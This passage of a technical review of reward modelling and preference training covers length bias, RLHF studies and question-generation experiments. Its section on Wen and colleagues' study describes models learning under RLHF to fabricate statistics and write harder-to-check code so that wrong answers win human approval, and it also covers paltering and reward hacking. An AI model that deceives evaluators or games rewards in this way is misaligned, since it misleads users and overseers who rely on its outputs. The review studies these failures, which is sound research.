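Suppose 70% of long answers are good and 40% of short ones are. A perfect reward that scores good answers 1 and bad ones 0 will average 0.7 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones. A method that forces these averages to be equal must underrate some good long answers or overrate some bad short ones. In Wang and colleagues' causal diagram, the part of an answer that length doesn't affect is also statistically independent of length. That assumption fails here because whatever makes an answer thorough also makes it long.

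The conditional version is less strict because it compares long and short answers separately within the preferred group and within the rejected group. If labellers always prefer good answers, it can therefore accept the perfect reward. But if labellers prefer long answers for their length, it also lets the reward reproduce that preference. The method can't distinguish these cases from the labels alone.

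Blunt corrections reduce performance in practice. One alternative that Li and colleagues tested simply subtracted 0.001 points from the reward for each token during PPO. The model's accuracy fell from 84% to 76% on school mathematics and from 72% to 65% on MMLU, although its RACE score rose. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty caused similar losses.

Removing suspect data isn't obviously safer. When Li and colleagues filtered out the comparisons with biased formatting, the preference for bold text and lists vanished, but the reward model's score fell by about 4 to 8 points on each part of RewardBench. They take this as evidence that filtering discards useful information. But if the filter removed only the planted comparisons, which contained no information about quality, the drop needs another explanation.

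The objection means that "no relation with length" is the wrong goal, but it doesn't justify leaving a reward model uncorrected. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, reward models scored vague answers higher, but people did not prefer them, and nobody benefits when a wrong answer outscores a correct one because it is short. Fein and colleagues set a narrower goal: verbosity alone shouldn't make a reward model score an incorrect answer above a correct one. To test for that, a developer has to know which answers are correct, which is easy for school mathematics and much harder for essays or advice.

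## Experiments that train on overall preference

An audit can show that a reward favours some wrong answers, but only a training run can show how that reward changes a language model's behaviour. In the experiments below, the reward comes from general judgements of quality, made by people or by a model, or from a proxy for those judgements. Most of the experiments use models from 2023 and 2024.

### More approval, about the same accuracy

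In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes answers more accurate or only more convincing. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model answered QuALITY questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the second, it wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, and they counted a program as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

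The researchers took two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They fine-tuned each on examples and then trained it with PPO. They used three rewards:

- The *general* reward for questions came from a reward model fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- The *task-specific* reward came from a reward model fitted to people's evaluations of answers and arguments about passages.
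- The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

The third reward uses no human ratings because the researchers had too few to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, people had judged programs mainly by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers designed the reward to imitate this. Its judgments had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, close to the 0.63 between one person and another.

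The evaluation used 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question with the passage available, and ten computer science or electronics students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs for 250 problems per task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after the PPO training.

| Reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts by evaluators | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
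|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. About half of the answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted should by itself have raised approval by about 12 points. Approval rose by only 6, which suggests that evaluators also rejected more of the correct answers.

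Most individual evaluators got worse (71%, 76% and 90% of them in the three set-ups), so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Evaluators also spent about as long on outputs from after training as on those from before, so laziness doesn't explain it either.

The outputs suggest how this happened. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. One began by defending option A and finished by defending option B. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, it supported the wrong option with fabricated economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. Its programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the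 evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The starting model's program was clearly laid out and passed 58% of the full set, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

As a control, the researchers repeated the training with correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, which indicates that their PPO code worked. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than it had under the original reward. On the questions, the training did not reward good explanations, so the explanations were unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. This side effect was much less dangerous than that of the original reward.

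### What the reward model could see

The question-answering result has a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, because the code cut every passage to 482 tokens before PPO training. When they checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, it rated the remaining text insufficient to determine the answer for 86–88% of the questions.

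The reward models were not given the passage. They received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could score an argument for sounding right but could not check it. One sign of this problem is that the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time in Chandna and colleagues' reruns of the original set-up.

They then repaired the set-up with the general reward by switching to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, giving both models the full passage, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where guessing gives 50%. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passage. But even with the cuts, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on something else in the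 old set-up.

This is good evidence against the original claim about accuracy but much weaker evidence about persuasion. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining wrong answers would have fooled people. They also instructed their reward model to consider whether the answer was correct and warned it against quotations that did not match the story, so the reward is much closer to a check of correctness than to a general preference.

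The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that developers with modest computing budgets often truncate inputs. They also said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because people with little time can't check a long article either.

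The second point has some merit, since people do rate summaries of reports they haven't read. But the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither choice, and a competent developer would try hard to avoid training on questions that the model can't answer. The size of the effect on questions is therefore not a sound estimate for ordinary RLHF. The experiment does show that a reward that can't measure correctness can make wrong answers more convincing to people who didn't help supply that reward.

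The reading-comprehension study had a related problem. Säuberli and Clematide's annotators had the text in front of them when they rated questions, so it was hard for them to notice when an answer could be guessed without it. In this experiment, the reward model did not have the text, so it could not detect wrong answers. In both cases, changing the information available to the annotators or the model would have helped more than asking for more careful judgements.

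The cuts may also make the control run harder to interpret. If it used the same shortened passages, the model must have improved either on the few questions it could still answer from the text or by guessing from clues in the questions and options, which an answer key can also reward.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different fault, misleading language. It compares a model before and after RLHF on four kinds: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with literally true statements. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. All four kinds became more common on the Marketplace benchmark, and there were increases on other tests too.

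### People or models as judges

If human approval is an unreliable guide to a particular fault, a model's approval might be a better or worse one. In the best-known comparison, Lee and colleagues trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 on preference judgments made either by people or by the largest PaLM 2. Human evaluators then compared the trained models with the supervised fine-tuned model that both started from.

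| Measure, judged by people | Starting model | Human feedback | Model feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, and people had no clear favourite when they compared the two trained models directly. These human evaluations are more informative than having PaLM 2 evaluate a model trained on PaLM 2's judgements.

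Both kinds of training produced longer answers, which people may prefer just because they are longer. After the researchers corrected for length, the trained models still did better than the starting model. On a third set of preferences, however, neither kind of feedback gave a meaningful improvement after the same correction, and the researchers left that set out of the main comparison.

Even a fairly inaccurate model produced useful preference labels. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 63% of summary comparisons, compared with 78% for the largest. Training on the smallest model's labels still produced summaries that people preferred to the starting model's 68% of the time. A plausible reason is that many of the labeling errors were random rather than systematic, so they partly averaged out over thousands of comparisons.

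Models with equal win rates can also have different faults. Lee and colleagues read the summaries and noticed that the model trained on human feedback sometimes invented details that the model trained on AI feedback did not, such as giving the writer's age as 20 when the post never mentioned it. The model trained on AI feedback sometimes wrote run-on sentences. When they had people rank 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the differences were not statistically significant. A sample that small could easily miss a real difference in a fault that appears in a few percent of summaries.

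The harmlessness result is the exception, because the researchers measured a particular fault and it became rarer. But the judges for that task had to choose the safer response, so they were already looking for the fault. The result therefore supports targeted feedback more than feedback on overall quality.

### Better feedback or better examples

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, questioned how much of the improvement comes from the feedback. (A different Sharma led the 2023 study of sycophancy.) Open-source developers at the time often fine-tuned a model on answers by GPT-3.5, then trained it further on GPT-4's comparisons of outputs. The second stage therefore introduced a stronger model as well as a different training method.

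To separate the two, the researchers trained several open models on one set of prompts. In the usual recipe, a model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and was then trained with DPO on GPT-4's comparisons for the other 90%. For most models, this raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But imitating GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When a model started by imitating GPT-4, training on GPT-4's comparisons gave little or no gain. The researchers found the same pattern when Claude provided both the answers and the comparisons.

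They offer a simulation with 100 possible answers as one explanation. A teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile for quality and a student's around the 40th. As the theory of reward training would predict, imitating the teacher works better than training the student on accurate comparisons of its own answers, because the student's samples include hardly any good answers to reinforce.

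In these experiments, the same model, with the same prompt, supplied the feedback and evaluated the results. The researchers chose this setup to give feedback its best chance, which makes the success of plain imitation more striking. It also makes the whole comparison depend on the preferences of GPT-4 and Claude, with no human check.

The finding suggests trying better examples first when removing a particular fault, as long as they come from a person or model without that fault. For the reading-comprehension task, the course authors' questions would have been better examples than GPT-4's, which were often guessable. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback, though, since people may recognise a good answer more reliably than they write one.

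### More wins, fewer satisfactory answers

The clearest case of win rate and quality moving in opposite directions comes from the Chinese company Tencent. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to compare answers to 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English, then trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO. About 20 people compared its answers to 240 new prompts with the starting model's, and also marked each answer as satisfactory or not. A satisfactory answer had to be honest, harmless and actually helpful.

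| Model | Wins against the starting model | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 62.9% |
| Ordinary RLAIF, early in training | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary RLAIF, middle | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Ordinary RLAIF, late | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| With corrected labels (HRLAIF), middle | 56.9% | 65.0% |

Midway through training, people preferred the new model's answers to the old model's more often than the reverse, yet fewer of the new answers were satisfactory. Li and colleagues examined individual cases and found that in most of the new model's wins, the old answer was already satisfactory and the new one was longer, more detailed or better laid out. The extra detail also introduced more errors.

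Suppose training ruins 5 answers in 100, and all 5 lose their comparisons. If better style lets the other 95 win 61% of the time, the overall win rate is still 58%. A win for a nicer layout counts as much as a win for replacing a wrong answer with a correct one.

The researchers traced the decline to GPT-3.5's preference labels. When people checked these labels, they found 78% correct on open questions, but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 tended to favour detailed, attractive answers whether or not they were right.

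To fix this, the researchers stopped asking for a general preference where a correct answer existed. GPT-3.5 compared each response's final answer with a known solution, and every correct response ranked above every incorrect one. It ranked the correct responses by their reasoning but did not rank the incorrect ones against each other. Labelling accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions. The researchers also added about 1,000 pairs in which a harmless response was preferred to a harmful one.

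The human results only weakly support the fix. On 240 prompts, ordinary RLAIF reduced the number of satisfactory answers by 11, while the corrected version increased it by 5, which could easily be due to chance. Satisfaction on multiple-choice questions rose from 60% to 75%, but each category had only 20 prompts, so the increase was three answers. On mathematics, satisfaction was 25% for all three models, even though the labels had become much more accurate.

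Standard benchmarks give stronger evidence that correcting the labels prevented damage. After 360 training steps, the average score on four of them had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with ordinary RLAIF but had not changed with the corrected labels. With longer training, both versions got worse.

### Dividing the labelling between people and models

Judge models have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5, and researchers now focus more on which comparisons to give to people and which to models than on which judge better overall. Lee and colleagues had tried combining human and model feedback and saw no improvement over human feedback alone, but they suspected that other ways of combining them might work.

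In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) decided for each comparison whether a person or a model should label it. The mixture produced better reward models than labels from either source alone. This suggests that people and models make different mistakes, and that one can predict from the comparison which source will be more useful.

*RLTHF* (2025) is designed to match the quality of fully human labelling with a small part of the human work. A general-purpose model labels every comparison, and a reward model is fitted to those labels. The reward model's scores help to identify the comparisons that are hard to label, and people label only those.

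A model can also check a signal that came from people. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong judge models that reason before they answer, even without extra training, handle unfamiliar inputs better than reward models trained on human preferences, but take much more compute to run. Its method uses the reward model by default and calls the judge when the reward model is uncertain.

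Uncertainty is a sensible way to find ordinary mistakes, but it works poorly for shared blind spots, because a reward model that has learned to favor a fault may score it with great confidence. Both of these methods could let such outputs through without further review.

Models are still weak substitutes for human evaluators when individual tastes matter. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model was given some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and predicted the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time and beat chance for 79% of buyers. The researchers consider this accurate enough for preliminary checks but not to replace human evaluation.

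Together, the recent results support using model feedback for most comparisons of general quality and human feedback for the cases that models handle badly. They provide less evidence about removing a fault that people overlook, because feedback is usually judged against human preference. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), for example, defines AI feedback as biased whenever the model's probability of preferring an answer differs from people's.

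### When the same judge trains and tests

Many of these experiments report a win rate from the judge that supplied the training signal, or from one very like it. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that such win rates can be misleading. Its simulator replaces human labellers with 13 combinations of models and prompts, and flips a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. According to the simulated judges, PPO training on these labels raised a model's win rate against an OpenAI model from 36.7% to 46.8%. When people judged, the win rate was 44% before training and 43% after.

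A ten-point gain thus disappeared when the judge changed. Model feedback could still be useful, as training on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt reached 50% with human judges, compared with 55% for training on human labels. The simulator also served its main purpose of ranking training methods very well. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the one that Dubois and colleagues obtained by training and testing with people. But even if PPO usually beats another method, a developer can infer little from that about whether a particular PPO-trained model has improved.

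The single GPT-4 prompt also hid over-optimisation, which usually shows up as a win rate that rises and then falls as optimisation continues. The win rate followed this pattern when people supplied both the labels and the verdicts, but it did not fall when GPT-4 supplied both. The researchers think this is because GPT-4's labels were much more consistent than people's, so a reward model could learn them more accurately. The GPT-4 curve shows that the model kept getting better at producing outputs GPT-4 preferred, and it would look the same if GPT-4 consistently favoured some fault.

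Changing the judge doesn't help if the new one also both labels the comparisons and evaluates the results. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mainly uses one reward model for both. To answer concerns about this, it repeats the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano in both roles, and its method raises the win rate from 57% with ordinary PPO to 70%. This is useful evidence that the method works with more than one judge, but it doesn't show that either judge is right about the summaries.

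Simple arithmetic shows why even a separate judge's win rate is a blunt instrument for a particular fault. Let $p_0$ be the share of outputs with the fault before training and $p_1$ the share afterwards. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge picks the output without the fault when only one of the two has it. If nothing else has changed and the outputs are otherwise equally good, the new model's win rate is

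$$\text{win rate} = 0.5 + (p_0 - p_1)\,(q - 0.5)$$

Suppose training cuts the share of guessable questions from 50% to 30%. A judge who always penalises the fault gives the new model a win rate of 60%. If the judge picks the better question only 60% of the time ($q = 0.6$), the win rate is 52%, which would take thousands of comparisons to distinguish reliably from chance. With $q = 0.5$, roughly what the reading-comprehension ratings suggest, the win rate stays at 50% even if the fault disappears.

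A gain in overall preference is not reliable evidence that training reduced the intended fault. A win rate of 60% could mean that the fault has become much rarer, or that the model now adds headings that raters like. To find out which, a developer has to count how often the fault occurs before and after training.

Researchers still need to count errors directly when different people do the final test. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had not supplied the training reward, had the passages or could run the programs, and earned more for being right. Their approval still rose while correctness did not improve, and the researchers could tell only because they had an answer key.

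## Experiments that train on the defect itself

Training can raise overall preference for a model's outputs without fixing a particular fault, so researchers have also trained models on direct scores of the fault. They have done this mostly in education, where faults are easy to name, such as a question that is too easy, a wrong option that fools nobody, or a hint that gives the answer away. In the main experiments, the measured fault became less common after training. But a model can often reduce the fault by making its outputs worse in some other way, and not every experiment checked for this.

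### Difficulty and guessability

Experiments on reading questions mostly train for *difficulty*, which is how often readers get a question wrong when they can see the text. *Guessability* is how often readers answer correctly without seeing the text. The table gives invented figures for four questions. Each question has four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Question | Correct with the text | Correct without it | Text informativity |
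|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about a detail that the text states clearly | 95% | 25% | 0.70 |
| Asks about a well-known fact that the text repeats | 95% | 80% | 0.15 |
| Requires readers to combine several parts of the text | 60% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Has a wrong option marked as correct | 5% | 25% | −0.20 |

Questions about the detail and the well-known fact are equally difficult, so rewarding difficulty doesn't train a model to favour the one that readers can't guess. The reward favours the wrongly marked question most, because it counts as difficult when readers who understand the text choose the right option and get no credit.

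Text informativity ranks the broken question last, but it also ranks the question about a simple detail above the one that takes more thought, so it can't replace a separate measure of difficulty.

### Rewarding questions that models get wrong

Thorne, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing the Difficulty of Automatically Generated Questions via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted harder questions for testing search systems in museums and archives. They started from SQuAD, a large collection of human-written questions whose answers are phrases in a short passage. Three question-answering models attempted about 8,000 of these questions with access to the passage. A question's difficulty score was the number of models that got it wrong. When two questions about the same passage had different scores, the researchers marked the harder one as preferred.

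The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons. On held-out comparisons, it picked the harder question 71% of the time, or 64% without the passage, so the wording alone carries some information about difficulty. They then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already learned to imitate SQuAD's questions.

The three answering models' accuracy fell from 0.654, 0.653 and 0.616 on questions written before PPO to 0.601, 0.606 and 0.582 on questions written after it. These models had also defined difficulty for the reward, so the result shows that training raised difficulty as the reward measured it, but does not show that other models or people would find the questions harder.

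In the independent check of whether people could answer the questions, annotators tried questions on 50 passages. The model's own answer was valid for 52% of them before PPO and for 52% or 56% afterwards, depending on how the researchers had trained the reward model. PPO therefore did not visibly increase the number of broken questions, but nearly half of the outputs were still unusable.

Some of the faults would have made questions look difficult. One passage described the explorer Zheng He as representing the Ming dynasty, and a model wrote a question asking what the Ming dynasty represented. Thorne and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to reverse relationships in the text to make questions harder, and sometimes did so where it made no sense. Another passage mentioned an unnamed museum, and models wrote questions about the Tate or the British Museum instead.

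The researchers tried to keep such questions out of the accuracy figures by including only those that both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated answerable, but the questions with invented museum names consistently passed this check. Even a small increase in unanswerable questions would matter, because accuracy fell by only three to five points. If their share of the accepted set rose by eight percentage points and the answering models failed all of them, accuracy would drop by about five points without the other questions becoming harder. There is no sign that this happened, since the model also wrote questions with invented names before PPO, but the human check covered only 50 passages, too few to rule it out.

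The share of outputs that passed the format rules and both judges rose from 49% to 54%. Thorne and colleagues had penalised badly formatted outputs during training, which is a simpler explanation for the rise than their own, that the model was learning what makes a good question. Among correctly formatted outputs, the share that was unanswerable stayed about the same.

Nobody tested whether the questions were guessable. The answering models always had the passage, so a question about a famous date could earn the same reward as one that depended on the passage. If guessability stayed the same while accuracy with the passage fell by five points, text informativity would also fall by five points.

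### The Rasch model and questions of a chosen difficulty

A count of how many models fail is a crude scale, and it depends on which models take the test. Test designers often use the *Rasch model* instead, which places readers and questions on one scale:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a reader's ability and $b$ is a question's difficulty. The formula is the same as Bradley and Terry's, except that each contest is between a reader and a question, and the reader wins by answering correctly. A reader whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if the ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below. Fitting the formula to a record of which readers answered which questions correctly gives an estimate of every ability and every difficulty.

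Tomikawa and Uto (2025), in *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization*, used this scale to train a model that writes reading questions at a requested difficulty. Testing people would have cost too much, so they built 77 question-answering models of varying ability. They took ten older language models, retrained the final layer of each on between 10% and 100% of a set of exam questions, and dropped the versions that scored below 30%. They then had the models answer nearly 88,000 questions from RACE, a collection of reading questions written by English teachers, and used the Rasch formula to calculate each question's difficulty.

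The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to write the teachers' questions, given the passage and the difficulty. They then trained it with DPO. For each passage and difficulty, the preferred output was the question with that difficulty, and the rejected output was another question about the same passage.

They tested the trained models by requesting questions at 61 difficulty levels, from −3 to 3, for each of 300 passages. The average error fell from 1.41 with fine-tuning alone to 1.07 with DPO. The table gives the average difficulty of the questions at three of the levels, including results for GPT-4.1 mini, which was given examples in its prompt instead of training.

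| Requested difficulty | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-tuning and DPO | GPT-4.1 mini with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | −1.25 | −1.89 | −1.22 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.32 | −1.55 |
| 2 (hard) | 1.25 | 2.18 | −1.21 |

The DPO model came close to the request on average, but individual questions were off by about one unit, the difference between a 50% and a 73% chance of a correct answer.

GPT-4.1 mini wrote easy questions regardless of the difficulty requested. The figures in the table come from prompts with 30 sets of examples, each containing one question at each of the three levels. Fewer examples worked no better. Tomikawa and Uto don't explain this failure. One likely reason is that the difficulty numbers describe how 77 particular models responded to a question, which is hard to infer from a few dozen examples. Another possibility is that GPT-4.1 mini writes clear questions, which the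 answering models find easy.

If so, unclear or broken questions may explain some of the trained models' apparent success at the hard end. The Rasch formula does not account for guessing. In this study, it implies that an answering model of median ability (−0.08) gets a question of difficulty 2 right only 11% of the time, although random choice among four options would give 25%. For accuracy to fall that far below chance, most models of that ability must favor wrong options, perhaps because a distractor is tempting or the answer key is wrong.

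Tomikawa and Uto had GPT-4.1 mini judge whether each question had exactly one correct option. It approved 91% of the teachers' questions, 72% of those from the fine-tuned model and 76% of those from the DPO model. These figures pool easy, medium and hard requests, so we can't tell from them whether the hard questions were broken more often. Some of the difficulty seems genuine, because among the questions the judge considered solvable, it classified a larger share of the harder ones as requiring readers to combine several sentences. This pattern was clearer after DPO.

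DPO barely improved answerability, which isn't surprising given the training data. Teachers had written both questions in every comparison, so the rejected question was usually sound but had the wrong difficulty. The data included no comparison in which a question lost because it had no correct answer. Tomikawa and Uto plan to add a judge's feedback on answerability to the training, which would target the fault directly.

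The same 77 models supplied the difficulty estimates for training and measured the difficulty of the new questions. No people took the tests. The answering models always had the passage, so the questions could have become easier or harder to guess without it.

### Wrong options that people choose

Another way to make a multiple-choice question harder is to keep its wording and improve its distractors. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2025) used unusually good data for this. A South Korean learning platform supplied computer-science questions that hundreds of students had answered, along with the share who chose each option.

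The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to predict which of two distractors more students would choose. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 64.0% for GPT-4o. On a sample of 60 pairs, it did about as well as two professors, at 70% and 71.7%. They then used this model to rank a mix of human-written and GPT-4o-written distractors for each question, and trained a second Mistral model with DPO to prefer the higher-ranked ones.

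For the independent check, 15 university students answered 40 questions. Each question had one distractor from each of four models and a "none of the above" option. The table shows how often students chose each model's distractors.

| Distractors written by | Times chosen | By the stronger half | By the weaker half | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 22 | 23 | 0.119 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82 | 38 | 44 | 0.162 |
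| Mistral, fine-tuned only | 74 | 32 | 42 | 0.194 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned and DPO | 86 | 39 | 47 | 0.212 |

The *discrimination index* is the share of the stronger students who answer a question correctly minus the share of the weaker students who do. It resembles text informativity in that a good question separates people who have what it tests from people who don't. A broken question scores badly on both measures because even the people who should get it right often get it wrong.

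This is a better test than another round of scoring by the ranker because real students chose the options, but it is small. Students chose the DPO model's distractors nearly twice as often as GPT-4o's, but only four more times than GPT-3.5's, out of 600 answers. Fine-tuning without DPO accounts for most of the advantage over GPT-4o. There is even less evidence that DPO improves discrimination between weaker and stronger students. The 15 students can't be divided into equal halves, and weaker students chose the DPO distractors 8 more times than stronger students did, compared with 10 more times for the model without DPO.

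GPT-3.5's high count may be partly due to invalid distractors, since students will often choose a "wrong" option that is actually correct. In a separate check, the DPO model wrote more valid distractors than GPT-3.5, especially for questions that asked for the incorrect statement. But Lee, Kim and Jo report that their model still produces some invalid distractors, and that its distractors for questions about concepts were sometimes too similar to the correct answer. They recommend review by experts or a strong model.

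The questions had no reading passages, so the problem of guessing answers without the text doesn't arise. The method might still reduce that problem in reading tests, since a distractor that appeals to someone who doesn't know the answer makes guessing harder. The ranker would have to learn from people who had not read the passage, because if it learned from people who had, it would favour distractors that confuse careful readers.

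In mathematics, teachers also want to know why a student chose a wrong option. In *LOOKALIKE*, Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write the wrong answer that a specific mistake would produce. One question asked for 130% of 40, and the stated mistake was to find 13% instead. That mistake gives 5.2, but a fine-tuned model wrote 12. A student might choose 12, but the teacher would then be misled about which mistake the student had made.

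The training signal came from about 1,400 questions for which teachers had written both the distractors and the mistakes behind them. The model generated several distractors for each mistake. Those that exactly matched the teacher's became preferred outputs, and the rest became rejected outputs. On new questions, exact matches rose from 44.8% with fine-tuning alone to 51.6%. Using the teacher's other distractors as the rejected outputs worked about as well, at 51.4%, so the model's own errors were not an especially valuable source of comparisons, although the model can produce as many as developers want.

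DPO alone made the outputs worse in other ways. When the researchers used it to train a model on the reverse task, explaining the mistake behind a distractor, the model's explanations grew longer and less like the teachers' with each pass through the data. They fixed this by alternating DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the teachers' examples. Without any such correction, exact matches on the distractor task reached only 48.0%.

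The human evaluation covered the explanations but not the distractors. Two annotators with teaching experience scored each explanation 1 if it fitted its distractor and 0 if it did not. The average score was 0.40 after fine-tuning, 0.59 after the full training and 0.81 for the teachers' own explanations. In some of the remaining errors, the model had apparently remembered an explanation from a similar question and applied it to the wrong distractor.

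### When good examples are enough

Feedback that gives away the answer leaves the student nothing to work out. *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues, 2024) measured this fault in short messages to pupils who had chosen a wrong answer in mathematics. GPT-4 checked whether each message was correct, avoided revealing the answer, made a useful suggestion, identified the pupil's mistake and sounded encouraging. An incorrect message scored zero, and any other message scored the share of these five conditions that it met.

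The researchers compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model before training, after fine-tuning on teachers' messages, and after DPO on comparisons derived from GPT-4's scores.

| Messages from | Does not reveal the answer | Correct | Makes a suggestion | Identifies the mistake | Encouraging | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, prompt only | 63% | 63% | 74% | 43% | 100% | 0.49 |
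| Fine-tuned on teachers' messages | 98% | 65% | 49% | 68% | 19% | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 96% | 77% | 95% | 86% | 57% | 0.71 |
| Teachers | 98% | 91% | 67% | 82% | 41% | 0.73 |

Fine-tuning the model to imitate the teachers almost eliminated the target defect before any preference training. The overall score did not change, because the messages also became less helpful and much less encouraging. The improvement was therefore not visible from that score alone.

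The fine-tuned model avoided giving away answers partly by saying very little. In one example, it wrongly told a pupil that they had simplified the second fraction incorrectly, and it offered no advice. DPO restored the suggestions and improved correctness, but the share of messages that revealed the answer rose from 2% to 4%. The scoring formula may explain this rise. It gives 0.8 to a message that reveals the answer but meets every other condition, and 0.4 to a correct message that hides the answer but meets no other condition. Training with these weights can therefore improve other qualities while making the target defect more common.

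Part of the gain in correctness came from the choice of rejected outputs. The researchers used a teacher's message about one wrong answer as the rejected message for a different wrong answer to the same question. The preferred and rejected messages both had the right style and often the same numbers, so the model had to use the pupil's actual mistake to tell them apart. DPO without these comparisons raised correctness to 70%, and adding them raised it to 77%.

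GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so two people graded 80 messages as a check on its judgement. GPT-4's grades agreed with theirs 91% of the time on whether a message revealed the answer, but only 77% of the time on correctness, because it tended to accept wrong feedback that sounded convincing. The reduction in revealed answers is well supported, but some of the gain in correctness could come from messages that sound more convincing to GPT-4 without being more accurate. Scarlatos and colleagues did not test whether pupils learned more.

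Imitation barely helped with a fault that depends less on style. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) studied the questions that models ask when they review scientific papers. These questions tend to be shallow, in that many could apply to almost any paper or are already answered in the paper under review. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on thousands of questions from human reviewers. Its questions then sounded like a reviewer's, but their score rose only from 0.02 to 0.03 out of 3.

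That score is the sum of three yes-or-no judgements: whether a question takes real thought to answer, cites evidence from the paper, and concerns the paper's actual content. The researchers fitted a reward model to experts' judgements of 572 questions. It agreed with the experts on 72% of held-out questions, compared with 53% for GPT-5 without special training. The researchers then used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model against the reward model.

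In a blind test on more than 100 papers, experts gave the trained model's questions an average score of 0.66, compared with 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.80 for OpenAI's o3 and 1.57 for human reviewers. The experts did not rate the model before training, so the only direct measure of improvement is the reward model's score, which rose from 0.28 to 0.55. Reward hacking doesn't seem to explain the gain, since the experts' scores for the trained model were slightly higher than the reward model's. Its questions were still much worse than the reviewers', especially at citing evidence, which they did successfully 13% of the time, compared with 46% for the reviewers' questions.

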